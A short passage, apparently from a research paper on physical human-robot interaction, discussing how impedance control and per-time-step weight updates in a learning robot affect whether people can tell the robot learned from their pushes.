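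An arm with only impedance control has no coupling, but it does not seem to mislead people for long, judging by the low ratings people gave its understanding in Bajcsy and colleagues' study. The learning mug robot is close to step coupling during a push because it updates its weights at every time step, but a person can notice this only when the plan changes. If a push changes the weights too little to change the path, the resistance also stays the same, so the person has no sign that the robot learned anything and may push much harder next time.
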